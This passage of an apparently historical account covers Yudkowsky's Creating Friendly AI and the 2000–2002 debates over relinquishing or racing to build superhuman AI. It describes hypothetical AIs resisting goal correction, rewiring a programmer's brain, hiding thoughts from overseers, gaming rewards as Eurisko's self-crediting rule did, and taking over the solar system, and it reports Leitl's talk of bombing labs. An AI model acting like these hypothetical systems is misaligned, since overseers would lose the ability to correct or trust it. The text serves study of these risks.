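Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. "Content" is knowing the right decision in a particular case, "acquisition" is being able to learn what is right, and "structure" is wanting to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest, but he expected general AI research to solve it, because an AI could not become clever enough to be dangerous without being good at learning. He expected nobody else to work on structure. For content, he provisionally relied on people's own wishes. He said the AI should not cause anyone pain, death or alteration against their will, should try to prevent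 these, and should try to do what people ask.

In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, the only thing the AI values for its own sake. Everything else is a subgoal, valued only for what the AI expects it to contribute. If a state of affairs is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of bringing it about, the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI learns that the event does not lead to that state, the event is worth nothing. Self-improvement is desirable because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. A plan that harms people never looks attractive to the AI in the first place, so Friendliness does not have to overrule it.

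Some critics doubted that a mind could learn without pleasure and pain. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an AI that learns from failure without feeling any frustration. It wants to make a loud noise, which it values at 100. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes come before thunder, and it is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, it expects a flash to work 95 per cent of the time. The expected gain from flashing its own monitor is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 × 100, or 76, while the act of flashing has a value of −1. It flashes the monitor and hears nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, its confidence drops to about 17 per cent. After a second failure its confidence is about 1 per cent, and it stops because the expected gain no longer outweighs the −1.

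The same arithmetic can make an AI persistent. Suppose its programmers tell it that curiosity brings a benefit only once in a thousand attempts, but that the benefit is huge. If it starts out 98 per cent sure of this, it will still be 90 per cent sure after 1,694 failures in a row.

### The programmers' word as evidence

A single top goal is dangerous if the programmers describe it wrongly. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the example of an AI that is certain of three goals. Its programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that if it lets them, it will later pursue only two of its three present goals, so it resists. The more certain it is about its goals, the more reason it has to prevent anyone from correcting them.

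His solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside its own head. He compared three ways in which an AI might understand its aim:

- If it aims at whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- If it aims at a fixed description, it has no reason to cheat but will fight any correction.
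- If it aims at the real thing that the description approximates, it gains nothing by changing the description to suit itself, and has a reason to listen when someone tells it the description is wrong.

The programmers' statements are then evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Yudkowsky illustrated this with 100,000 possible worlds and an action that the AI is 90 per cent confident is Friendly.

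| | Programmers call it Friendly | Programmers call it unfriendly | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| It is unfriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers call the action unfriendly, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the programmers are right in 9,000 of them, so its confidence that the action is unfriendly rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

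That jump depends almost entirely on the figure of 9, which means that the programmers condemn a Friendly action only once in 10,000 times. If the AI thought they did so one time in ten, the 9 would become 9,000, and after their warning it would think the action as likely to be Friendly as not. At first, the AI also trusts the programmers because they tell it that they are reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but thought it tolerable, because the AI could check their statements against experience. For the same reason, he forbade programmers to exaggerate. If one in five of their "99 per cent certain" statements proved false, the AI would learn to read "99 per cent" as 80 per cent.

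He warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough. If a signal, such as a typed message, always shifts the probabilities, the AI may come to treat the signal as the real goal and try to control it. To avoid this, the AI has to understand that the message matters only because someone who knows about Friendliness wrote it.

### Correcting the people who built it

The programmers might also be sincerely wrong, and an AI that learned only their conclusions would inherit their mistakes. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn how the programmers had reached those conclusions, an approach he called "shaper/anchor semantics". Shapers are the causes behind a moral judgement, such as a wish to be consistent, a factual belief or a dislike of bias. Anchors are particular judgements that keep the AI stable while its understanding of the shapers is incomplete.

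An imaginary planet from earlier in Yudkowsky's book shows why the causes matter. Its politicians argue bitterly over whether to drive on the left or the right, and treat this as a moral question. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that understood this shared goal could check the accident figures, while one that had only copied a party's slogan would have no way to correct it. Yudkowsky also thought the programmers' motives mattered. If a programmer gave the AI a value they were secretly ashamed of, the AI should notice the conflict with what the programmers had said about making good decisions.

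"Causal validity semantics" extends this to the AI's own construction. The AI treats each line of its code as evidence that a programmer thought the line was a good idea. If the line comes from a typing error, or from a prejudice the programmer would disown, the AI has reason to change it. The AI checks whether the process that produced a part of its design was sound, and a part cannot be more valid than its cause.

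Yudkowsky hoped that these methods would make the starting point matter less and less, until different teams would end up with the same Friendly AI. He thought this would happen only if the AI started with enough correct content to recognise an improvement. He argued that even a convinced moral relativist uses logic and factual beliefs when thinking about ethics, and that better information should improve both. This argument supports some convergence, but it does not show that two well-informed people who care about different things would agree.

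### Injunctions and controlled ascent

Before an AI can reason well about any of this, it needs simpler protection in the form of injunctions, which are rules it follows even when its own calculations suggest otherwise, much as a traveller might always leave half an hour early for the airport. An ethical injunction has no exceptions. Yudkowsky thought such a rule made sense when an AI that broke it was more likely to be mistaken than right.

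Yudkowsky's main example was that an AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A young AI might decide that concealment was justified because the programmers would panic and rewrite it. But if it expects them to panic, they would probably have good reason to, so its wish to hide is evidence that something has gone wrong. An AI that understood this would help to build safeguards against its future self. Yudkowsky suggested keeping a readable log of the AI's thoughts on a medium it could not alter, so that the log would record any intention to hide before the AI could act on it. He also described a "flight recorder" that would store every input with exact timing, so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's mind at any moment, but he expected it to be too expensive for the Institute.

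He acknowledged a paradox in the rule against hiding. A mature AI should be able to recognise when the rule no longer applies, but a young one that thinks itself mature has probably gone wrong. He proposed letting the AI drop the rule once it was far more intelligent than humans, with a healthy margin for error. This proposal relies on the earlier argument that an AI has no urge to flatter itself. He also conceded that an AI that had stopped being Friendly would probably ignore injunctions. The main use of injunctions was to let a Friendly AI and its programmers prepare for that possibility together.

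He proposed a "controlled ascent" in case of a sudden takeoff. An AI that noticed its intelligence rising very quickly would hold back until the programmers had caught up on its Friendliness. This was another voluntary safeguard, and it would work only if the AI could tell that it was taking off and was already Friendly enough to want to wait.

### One mistaken instruction

Yudkowsky traced one instruction, "Love thy mommy and daddy", through four versions of the design. In each version, the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of its programmer.

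The first AI treats its goals as correct by definition. When the programmer protests and tries to change them, the AI replies that changing them would mean fewer copies, and continues as before.

The second has a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goal system. It accepts that making copies was a mistake, then realises it could satisfy him far more thoroughly by rewiring his brain. It disregards his objections because he will have none after the rewiring.

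The third uses causal validity semantics. It knows that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane programmer wants, and that his latest statement is probably based on better information than his first. It agrees to change, but it transformed the American Midwest during the conversation.

The fourth also has well-integrated external reference semantics, some ethical injunctions and practice at handling its own mistakes. It still thinks it should probably make copies. But it remembers having been wrong about its goals before, and reasons that a ten-second delay would do very little harm, whereas destroying the Midwest by mistake would be terrible. It asks the programmer, who is horrified, and it strengthens the habits that led it to ask.

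The fourth AI understands "love" no better than the first. It avoids disaster because it is uncertain, asking takes little effort, and it can guess that people would mind losing the Midwest. That guess requires a fair amount of knowledge about human values. The programmer also has to be able to understand the question. "Did you mean copies of you?" is easy to answer, but a superintelligence's real plans might be too complex to put in a sentence, and a programmer might approve a harmful one without seeing what was wrong with it.

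### The failures he expected

In Yudkowsky's most famous example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on the proof, and everyone dies. This resembles Minsky's machine for the Goldbach conjecture, but Yudkowsky analysed how such a failure could happen and identified two ways.

In one, the AI is Friendly but fails to think far enough ahead, and it pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. He proposed that the AI estimate roughly how much matter an action would affect, and think much harder about large actions. He also argued that an AI able to dismantle planets would be intelligent enough to notice that this kills people. In the other, someone makes proving the hypothesis the AI's only supergoal. He called this "sheer gibbering stupidity", since the person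 would be leaving out their reason for wanting a proof and everything else they care about. His design, if it worked, would prevent the first disaster but not the second, because a builder that reckless would not use it. He left the question of other people's projects to the book's chapter on policy.

An AI might also reward itself instead of doing its job. This failure is now often called wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains. Lenat had already seen something like it in Eurisko, the program that had encouraged Yudkowsky's earlier plan. Eurisko scored its rules of thumb by how much they contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, and its score soon reached 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat stopped this by putting a small part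 of the code where the program could not change it.

Yudkowsky thought this would work for young AIs but not for one that could rewrite everything. For a mature AI, he relied instead on how it would judge its options. If it imagined a future in which its success counter was huge but nobody had been helped, it would judge that future a disaster by its present goals. This answer works if the AI's goal is about people, but if training has given it the goal of a high counter, the same reasoning leads it to protect the counter. The answer therefore depends on how well the AI's goal can be made to refer to the outside world.

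He listed several less dramatic failures:

- An AI might wipe part of its memory through a million tiny decisions, none of them large enough to trigger a check.
- It might form a bad habit. If someone asks it the time between 6.22 and 6.53 every evening for eight weeks, it might answer "six" out of habit at 7.13.
- Breeding AIs by selection could strip out their Friendliness. If only the best chess players survive, any concern that does not help to win at chess will eventually disappear.

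Yudkowsky expected programmers to see a hundred innocent mistakes before one that affected Friendliness, and dozens of obvious catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. He found this somewhat reassuring, because they could learn from each mistake until the AI became powerful. But he also described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which an early error damages the goal system unnoticed and has no visible effect until the AI is clever enough to conceal it. In that case, a lack of visible errors would not prove that the AI was Friendly.

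### What nobody knew how to build

Goertzel called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and Drexler also praised it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had built a seed AI, the kind of machine his design was meant to make Friendly, and that its toolbox was unknown. He explained that each labelled box in his diagrams, such as "Fulfill user requests", stood for a complex of memories and experiences. No program of the time could form such a concept, yet the design depended on the AI forming concepts of programmers, their knowledge and Friendliness itself.

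Even the simple checks required common sense. People know to look at the pavement before dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window, and they know that opening a bottle of Coke needs no such check. Yudkowsky warned that an AI with 32 fast processors might be several orders of magnitude worse than a human at spotting dangerous actions. He thought self-improving rules like Eurisko's could probably close the gap, but added that he could be wrong.

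Testing was another unsolved problem. He wanted mature AIs to hold "wisdom tournaments", in which an AI would work out how it would have behaved with false beliefs, faulty hardware or an instinct to kill. Running the altered version would show this, but it would also mean creating a hostile AI and hoping it stayed confined. He wrote that he was not quite sure how to avoid this. His best idea was a "shadowself", an imagined mind whose every thought the real AI could watch and stop.

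No one could test the design on paper either. Yudkowsky had not proved that his method of learning from failure was consistent, and he offered anyone who settled the question a credit in that section of the book. He also distrusted mathematics in general, holding that any form of thinking simple enough to formalise was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. The builders would therefore have to judge the design by argument until they had a working AI, and he had already said that the first AI to become superhuman must not make even one irreversible error.

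*Creating Friendly AI* required builders to supply some correct values at the start. It had therefore already moved away from the belief that any superintelligence would find out what was right, a belief Yudkowsky rejected outright in 2008. But in the book he still hoped that different teams, with different mistakes, would arrive at the same AI. Without a moral truth for them all to find, that outcome depends on people's underlying values being similar enough and on the builders passing on the right ones.

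## 2000 to 2002: stop AI research, or build a friendly AI first?

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for people who had already decided to build a superhuman machine. While he was working on it, others argued that nobody should build one, or at least not yet. Both sides accepted that such a machine could kill everyone. They disagreed about whether it was possible to stop anyone from building one, and about what would happen if people tried and failed.

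### Joy's case for relinquishment

The best-known call to stop came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy wrote that he became alarmed in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of intelligent machines as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. Progress in molecular electronics later persuaded him that computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 could exist by 2030. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that a robot species that copied itself would be only a small step further.

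Joy worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Twentieth-century weapons had also needed rare materials, secret information or large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would let small groups and even individuals cause mass destruction.

Joy saw no safe way to live with these technologies. Drexler's active shields might malfunction and attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack its own body. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

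Joy took the renunciation of biological weapons as his model. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them because they would be hard to create but easy for terrorists or hostile states to copy. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted a similar system of inspection for the new technologies, on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. He admitted that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets, and that civilian and military uses of the new technologies were hard to separate.

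The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Giving up AI would also mean losing a great deal of useful software, whereas germ weapons had no market, so countries lost little by giving them up.

The Extropians answered Joy within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the Extropy Institute's website in May 2000, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought hard about these dangers.

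### Leitl's threat

Leitl was one of those people, and he came close to agreeing with Joy. In September 2000 someone on the Extropians list asked him how to make sure AIs stayed friendly, and he knew of no method. He expected builders to breed AIs with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the most successful. His only suggested safeguard was to build no such AIs until uploading was mature. He thought relinquishment could not last, but speeding up some technologies and holding back others might work.

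Leitl soon went further. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, quoted him as saying that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people running them, who would have had the skill to create an AI and might have worked hard on Friendliness. He argued that voting and laws suit repeated decisions, but that creating the first superhuman AI would be a single engineering decision made by one group. In his view, politics and force would only make a good result less likely, so people would have to trust the engineers.

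Less than an hour later Yudkowsky posted a correction. He trusted researchers' good intentions but thought they also needed competence, and he was not enthusiastic about relying on the competence of whoever built AI first. All he could do, he wrote, was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

Hanson found it inconsistent that Yudkowsky trusted scientists when, a week earlier, he had refused to rely on EarthWeb because it could be stupid about emotional subjects. EarthWeb was a scenario in which people, markets and software would make decisions together. Hanson called Yudkowsky's faith in scientists "the Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. He argued that if scientists knew better and people realised it, nobody would bet against them, and they would end up steering the markets anyway. This is a good objection, because Yudkowsky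 had explained why outsiders would make mistakes but had given hardly any reason to think that insiders would not.

Leitl defended himself by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers who would not listen would be dead, whereas if they were wrong, everyone would be, including any aliens within millions of light years. Yudkowsky replied that stopping an AI by mistake could also kill everyone, since it would leave the Earth exposed to grey goo, and that Leitl would have committed murder as well. By Leitl's rule, he said, anyone who distrusted uploading could kill the people working on it, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl for slowing down AI. Leitl accepted that he might become a target and that whoever was in charge would make errors. But he thought a runaway AI was worse than grey goo, because colonies away from the Earth could survive goo or an engineered plague but would still be vulnerable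 to a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument works against private killing, but it does not rule out a public law that a government applies to everybody. Leitl soon moved towards something like that. On 3 October he wrote that he had no complete solution, but wanted to reduce the number of projects that could set off a catastrophe during a dangerous period for humanity. He admitted that enforcement would be oppressive and violent, and would quickly do more harm than good by provoking rebellion. He wanted no regulation until AI came close to being truly dangerous.

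Brian Atkins, another poster, asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed. Leitl argued that even the best possible program could not exceed human intelligence on hardware below a certain amount of memory and speed. He added that the internet as a whole was already large enough, so people would also have to secure it against self-spreading programs.

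Leitl said the logic of the debate had led him to a position he would never have dreamed of holding. He asked Yudkowsky to consider whether his machine would turn out as he intended. Yudkowsky answered that he would not have to judge this in advance. Before attempting the real takeoff, his team could watch how the AI handled ambiguous requests, and wait until it had changed its own philosophy or design at least once, without help, and stayed Friendly. This test would catch many ordinary mistakes, but not an AI that had learned to hide its goals, a possibility Yudkowsky discussed in *Creating Friendly AI*.

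### Finney's five conditions

Finney thought Leitl was far too sure of himself. Before a self-improving AI could cause the disaster Leitl feared, he wrote, five things had to be true:

- The evolutionary method produces some kind of AI.
- The AI keeps improving itself without hitting a bottleneck.
- It wants to wipe out humans.
- It succeeds.
- This is a bad thing.

He had doubts about all of them. Decades of work had not produced human-level intelligence. An AI as clever as an average person might do little to improve itself, since an average person probably could not contribute much to AI research. Complexity might also grow faster than intelligence, so that each smarter mind would find it harder to see how to improve itself. An AI might find people useful and keep them. History and evolution also included many cases in which the more intelligent side had not won.

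A chain of conditions like this can look more reassuring than it is. If each of the first four has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of extinction is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent. Even 6 per cent would justify great caution, but Finney's point was that bombing a laboratory on such odds is much harder to justify. J. R. Molloy, another poster, suggested replacing the assumptions with experiments on wild self-improving AI, which Leitl wanted to prevent.

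The last condition started a separate argument. Finney distinguished between mindless grey goo and a curious, exploring intelligence more conscious than humans. He pointed out that people kill less intelligent animals for food every day, and said that from far enough away the replacement of humanity "may not be entirely evil". Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, replied that seeing humanity destroyed rather than transformed was "as bad as it gets". She asked what framework would let anyone step outside humanity and judge otherwise. Hanson answered that one could prefer AIs under any framework that values things for something other than their human DNA.

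Hanson was right about the principle, but it doesn't settle much. Some possible AI might be a worthy successor, but the first one built in a hurry might not be. A machine that turns the solar system into a computer for solving one mathematical problem is closer to grey goo than to Finney's explorer. Someone can also value AIs highly and still think it wrong to kill the people already alive.

Leitl thought the speed of growth mattered more. An AI that developed slowly would have reasons to return people's kindness, while one that developed fast would treat them as raw material. Hanson found it hard to argue against caution, but expected AIs to grow slowly enough to learn to reciprocate.

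Atkins also objected to Leitl's plan for a temporary "culling of the most dangerous branches" of research. Leitl had suggested screening for brilliant but disturbed people and locking them up. She answered that sane people make catastrophic decisions too. She wanted open research, so that others would notice dangerous work early. She also wanted an attractive picture of the future that researchers and the public could support, though she did not know its details. Her preferred outcome was for humanity to become the superintelligence instead of building a separate one. Leitl liked this idea because he expected a mind that began as human to keep its compassion for at least the first few steps.

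### Waiting until people are ready

By April 2001 Leitl was asking for more time. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he agreed with Joy about the danger and said people should "just hold the horses until we're ready". Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, asked what being ready would mean. Leitl answered that people had to become less vulnerable by uploading themselves. He said they would eventually be indistinguishable from AIs, and the threat of extinction would disappear.

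Leitl also explained why this would be difficult. Hardware was improving much faster than software, so more and more computing power was going to waste. Once someone bred a program that used this power well, and the program got onto the network, people might die as a side effect of its growth. Uploading would take longer, because nobody understood the brain well enough to simplify it and a computer would have to imitate it neuron by neuron. An AI that had evolved on the same machine would be many orders of magnitude more efficient.

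If Leitl was right about this, a delay would have to last a long time, while the means of breaking it became cheaper every year. He also admitted that the first people to upload might grow impatient and refuse to wait for the rest.

### The arithmetic of a failed ban

Yudkowsky answered with a calculation about existential risks, Bostrom's term for risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He compared a certain 20 per cent risk with a gamble that gave a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk, for a total risk of 59.4 per cent. The certain 20 per cent is obviously better, but he thought people who could not tolerate any existential risk would choose the gamble because only it offered a chance of complete escape. He called this the emotional basis of Joy's position. The 60 per cent represented the risk if a ban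 failed and left rogue groups to develop AI or nanotechnology in secret.

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used more extreme figures. He gave the gamble a 5 per cent chance of escaping the risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, which makes the overall risk 85.5 per cent.

Both results assume that a ban has only a tiny chance of working. If a ban works with probability *p*, the total risk in the April example is (1 − *p*) × 60 per cent, which falls below 20 per cent once *p* is greater than two thirds. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's other figures but thinks a ban has a 70 per cent chance of working should therefore support it. Joy considered verification difficult but not impossible, so he could favour relinquishment because he was more optimistic about inspections, without being unusually averse to risk.

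The threshold also moves with the other two numbers:

| Assumptions | Risk from building | Risk after a failed ban | Chance of success a ban needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2001 | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | 20% | 90% | 78% |
| A failed ban does less damage | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Building is a coin flip | 50% | 60% | 17% |

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky himself guessed that there was an even chance the Powers would treat people well. If he had kept that estimate, even a ban on AI research with a one in five chance of working would have been worth trying.

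Leitl wanted a delay, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Suppose that building AI carries a 20 per cent risk and that a successful delay would halve it to 10 per cent. If a failed delay would raise the risk to 60 per cent, delay is the safer choice only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. If failure would raise the risk only to 30 per cent, the chance needs to be more than 50 per cent. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how much a failed attempt would raise the risk.

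Yudkowsky chose his figures for illustration and did not base them on evidence. He told Leitl that anyone who wanted to slow down should explain why slowing down would reduce the risk, in as much detail as he had explained why it would increase the risk. His explanation relied on the order in which technologies would arrive and on competition between AI projects.

### Why the order mattered

Yudkowsky thought success with Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than success with nanotechnology would do to make AI safe. An assembler has no conscience, but a Friendly AI could refuse to design nanotechnological weapons while working enthusiastically on defences against them. He said this argument did not depend on which technology was more dangerous in itself.

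Suppose AI and nanotechnology would each carry a 50 per cent risk of extinction if developed first. Suppose also that a Friendly AI would cut the later risk from nanotechnology to 10 per cent, whereas safe nanotechnology would cut the later risk from AI only to 45 per cent. If AI comes first, humanity survives both with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the probability is 0.5 × 0.55, or 27.5 per cent. But this calculation leaves out what people might learn about AI in the meantime. If the extra years of research cut the risk from AI to 10 per cent, the chance of survival would be 45 per cent in either order.

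In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom also wanted superintelligence first. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. The main exception he allowed was that people who thought, as Leitl did, that superintelligence should come from uploading might prefer nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

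Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. Asteroids were tenth of eleven. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. The ranking understates his concern about AI, because he also listed flawed superintelligence among the futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but most of what people value is lost. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

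Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and he noted that a single breach might be fatal. He proposed "differential technological development", holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Leitl had made much the same suggestion in one sentence in September 2000.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom accepted the use of force as a last resort. He argued that if uncontrolled assemblers would very probably destroy the living world, and a country refused to join a system for controlling them, other countries would be right to put pressure on it, then threaten it and finally attack. His example was nanotechnology, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI laboratory if the danger were as clear. Finney questioned Leitl's proposal because he doubted that anyone could know the danger was that clear.

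### The race between builders

Yudkowsky also argued that delay would favour careless builders. Faster computers reduce the insight a team needs to build an AI, but not the insight it needs to make that AI Friendly. As the requirement for building an AI falls, the best project would be the first to meet it. In 2001, when a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, anyone able to build an AI would have to be a genius and could probably handle Friendliness too. Later, any good hacker might be able to build one, and eventually an AI might arise by accident. He concluded that people should create a Friendly AI shortly after AI first became feasible.

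Yudkowsky did not expect careful teams to be much slower than careless ones. Vinge had argued that strict safety rules would weaken a machine, so competition would favour the dangerous model. Yudkowsky predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the AI, and that differences in funding or talent would matter more. He based this prediction on his own theory of a machine that nobody had built.

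His own theory implied that the prediction would fail once computing power was so plentiful that people could breed AIs as easily as design them. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skimped on it would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, "but not a hundred".

He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why the number of projects matters. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is 82 per cent for ten projects (0.98¹⁰) and 13 per cent for a hundred (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the projects copied one another, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the number would matter less.

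This argument supports Leitl as much as Yudkowsky. Leitl wanted to reduce the number of dangerous projects, and a government that cut their number from a hundred to ten would greatly improve the odds. The Institute was adding a project of its own, though it was also trying to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness.

Yudkowsky hoped that the first Friendly AI would end the race. In his "Sysop Scenario", named after the operator of a computer system, it would become a kind of operating system for the solar system and step in when anyone tried to harm someone else. Without it, new AIs would keep appearing, and any of them might cause disaster. He compared this to turning over cards from a deck until the ace of spades comes up. If each AI had a 2 per cent chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would pass one half with the thirty-fifth AI. He said the programmers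 should not choose the Sysop Scenario themselves, and that a Friendly AI would choose it only if it was the best way to protect people.

A race would also put pressure on careful teams. Yudkowsky said the pause in a controlled ascent had to be short compared with the differences in speed between projects. A team with a narrow lead would therefore have little time for the checks his design relied on.

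### The case against regulation

Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies, but Yudkowsky did not believe any such "we" existed. He argued that people who could agree to give them up could more easily agree to end world hunger. He suggested trying the idea first on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. If governments banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving and bring it within reach of disobedient countries, then smaller groups, and then a lone hacker in a basement. He thought a ban would delay AI by a few years and ensure that someone who ignored the ban built it.

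The nuclear comparison is less one-sided than he suggested. Governments have not abolished nuclear weapons, but treaties, inspections and export controls have helped keep the number of countries that own them below a dozen. Controls can slow a technology without eliminating it, and given the figures above, a delay may be worthwhile.

He had more specific objections to milder regulation. He thought the main existing protection was that the most advanced projects had the brightest researchers, who were most likely to understand Friendliness. A review board would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and it would interfere with all the others. He expected politicians to demand Asimov's laws and other "unbreakable" restraints, and to see an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole. An official theory of Friendliness would also discourage people from improving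 on it.

Yudkowsky doubted that inspectors could check what mattered. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended encrypting the blueprint inside a self-copying machine so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could confirm this encryption fairly easily and, with more effort, might establish that an AI had a particular design feature. But nobody could prove in court that the AI's programmers had been honest with themselves about their motives. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

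His alternative was "selective support", which meant speeding up a chosen technology. A ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power, whereas each new supporter of a project helps a little. He also accepted informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing, using test problems and lists of design features.

Several of these arguments weaken Yudkowsky's position. If faster computers let less gifted teams build AI, the leading projects will not always have the researchers who best understand Friendliness, and a mediocre review board becomes more useful. If inspectors cannot verify Friendliness, other researchers will struggle to do so too, and the public has only the builders' word. Yudkowsky also concentrated on rules about how an AI should think, but Leitl had already mentioned hardware, which inspectors can count without any theory of Friendliness.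 A government could also limit the number of projects or require tests. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard soon made regulation part of a rival proposal.

### Leitl without a plan

The argument resumed in June 2002. Leitl asked for fewer of the most dangerous experiments during the period of high vulnerability, and for faster work on technologies that would make people less vulnerable. He said he liked AI "just fine", and objected only to an AI above human level improving itself while people could only watch. Ames (2002), another poster, replied that millions of computers could run such experiments, so nobody could curtail them. He equated relinquishment with suicide, and thought bad people would use AI even if good people refused to.

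Yudkowsky, who believed that humanity would either reach a Singularity or go extinct, predicted that a slowdown would stop nonprofit and university researchers before companies, companies before the military, and democracies before rogue states. He asked Leitl how, specifically, anyone would prevent this.

Leitl had once sketched an answer in an online chat. Before anyone built an AI, a small group of uploads would hold off on enhancing their own intelligence, scan a few million people, distribute them around the solar system and then remove all restrictions. Yudkowsky asked how the world could have enough computing power for millions of uploads without anyone using some of it to create an AI. Leitl now said that he had no specific scenario, and that the burden of proof lay with the person trying to change all the rules.

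Leitl had no plan for a delay, so he could not show that one was nearly as likely to succeed as Yudkowsky's figures required. Yudkowsky's estimate of a 20 per cent risk from building AI was no better supported, because it depended on a kind of machine that nobody knew how to make.

They also disagreed about power. Leitl did not trust any human being to build such an AI. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would learn its morality from its programmers but give them no special status, so it would listen to Leitl as readily as to him. Leitl thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the ruler was like. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between making it impossible to shoot someone and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the threat caused more fear and worked less well. But Yudkowsky had objected, in his case against regulation, to the principle "I have a bright idea,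 so give me power over others". A team that builds a mind able to govern the solar system claims far more power than any regulator, even if the team intends to give that power away.

Finney thought both men took too much for granted. He saw little evidence that AI research was on track to succeed, and pointed to the failure of Cyc, Lenat's long-running attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down facts one at a time. Four days later Leitl wrote that if he thought efforts like Yudkowsky's had a chance, he would use plastic explosive instead of words. He said he was arguing because the ideas might motivate someone more likely to succeed.

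## 2002 to 2006: Bill Hibbard's rival proposal

Leitl wanted to delay AI but could not explain how. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to build a safe superhuman machine and a law requiring everyone to build it that way. He published the idea in 2001 and expanded it into a book the next year. His arguments with Yudkowsky, in 2003 and again in 2006, became the movement's most detailed technical dispute.

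### Machines that love people

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, agreed with Yudkowsky that rules like Asimov's would fail. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to use reinforcement learning to control what the machine valued. In this method, the designer decides which results earn a high score, and the program tries different actions and gradually learns which ones score well.

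Hibbard wanted the score to come from human happiness. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into a much more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy. It would also learn to predict happiness, and its predictions would count towards the score. Hibbard described this as giving the machine an emotion, which he called "unconditional love for all humans".

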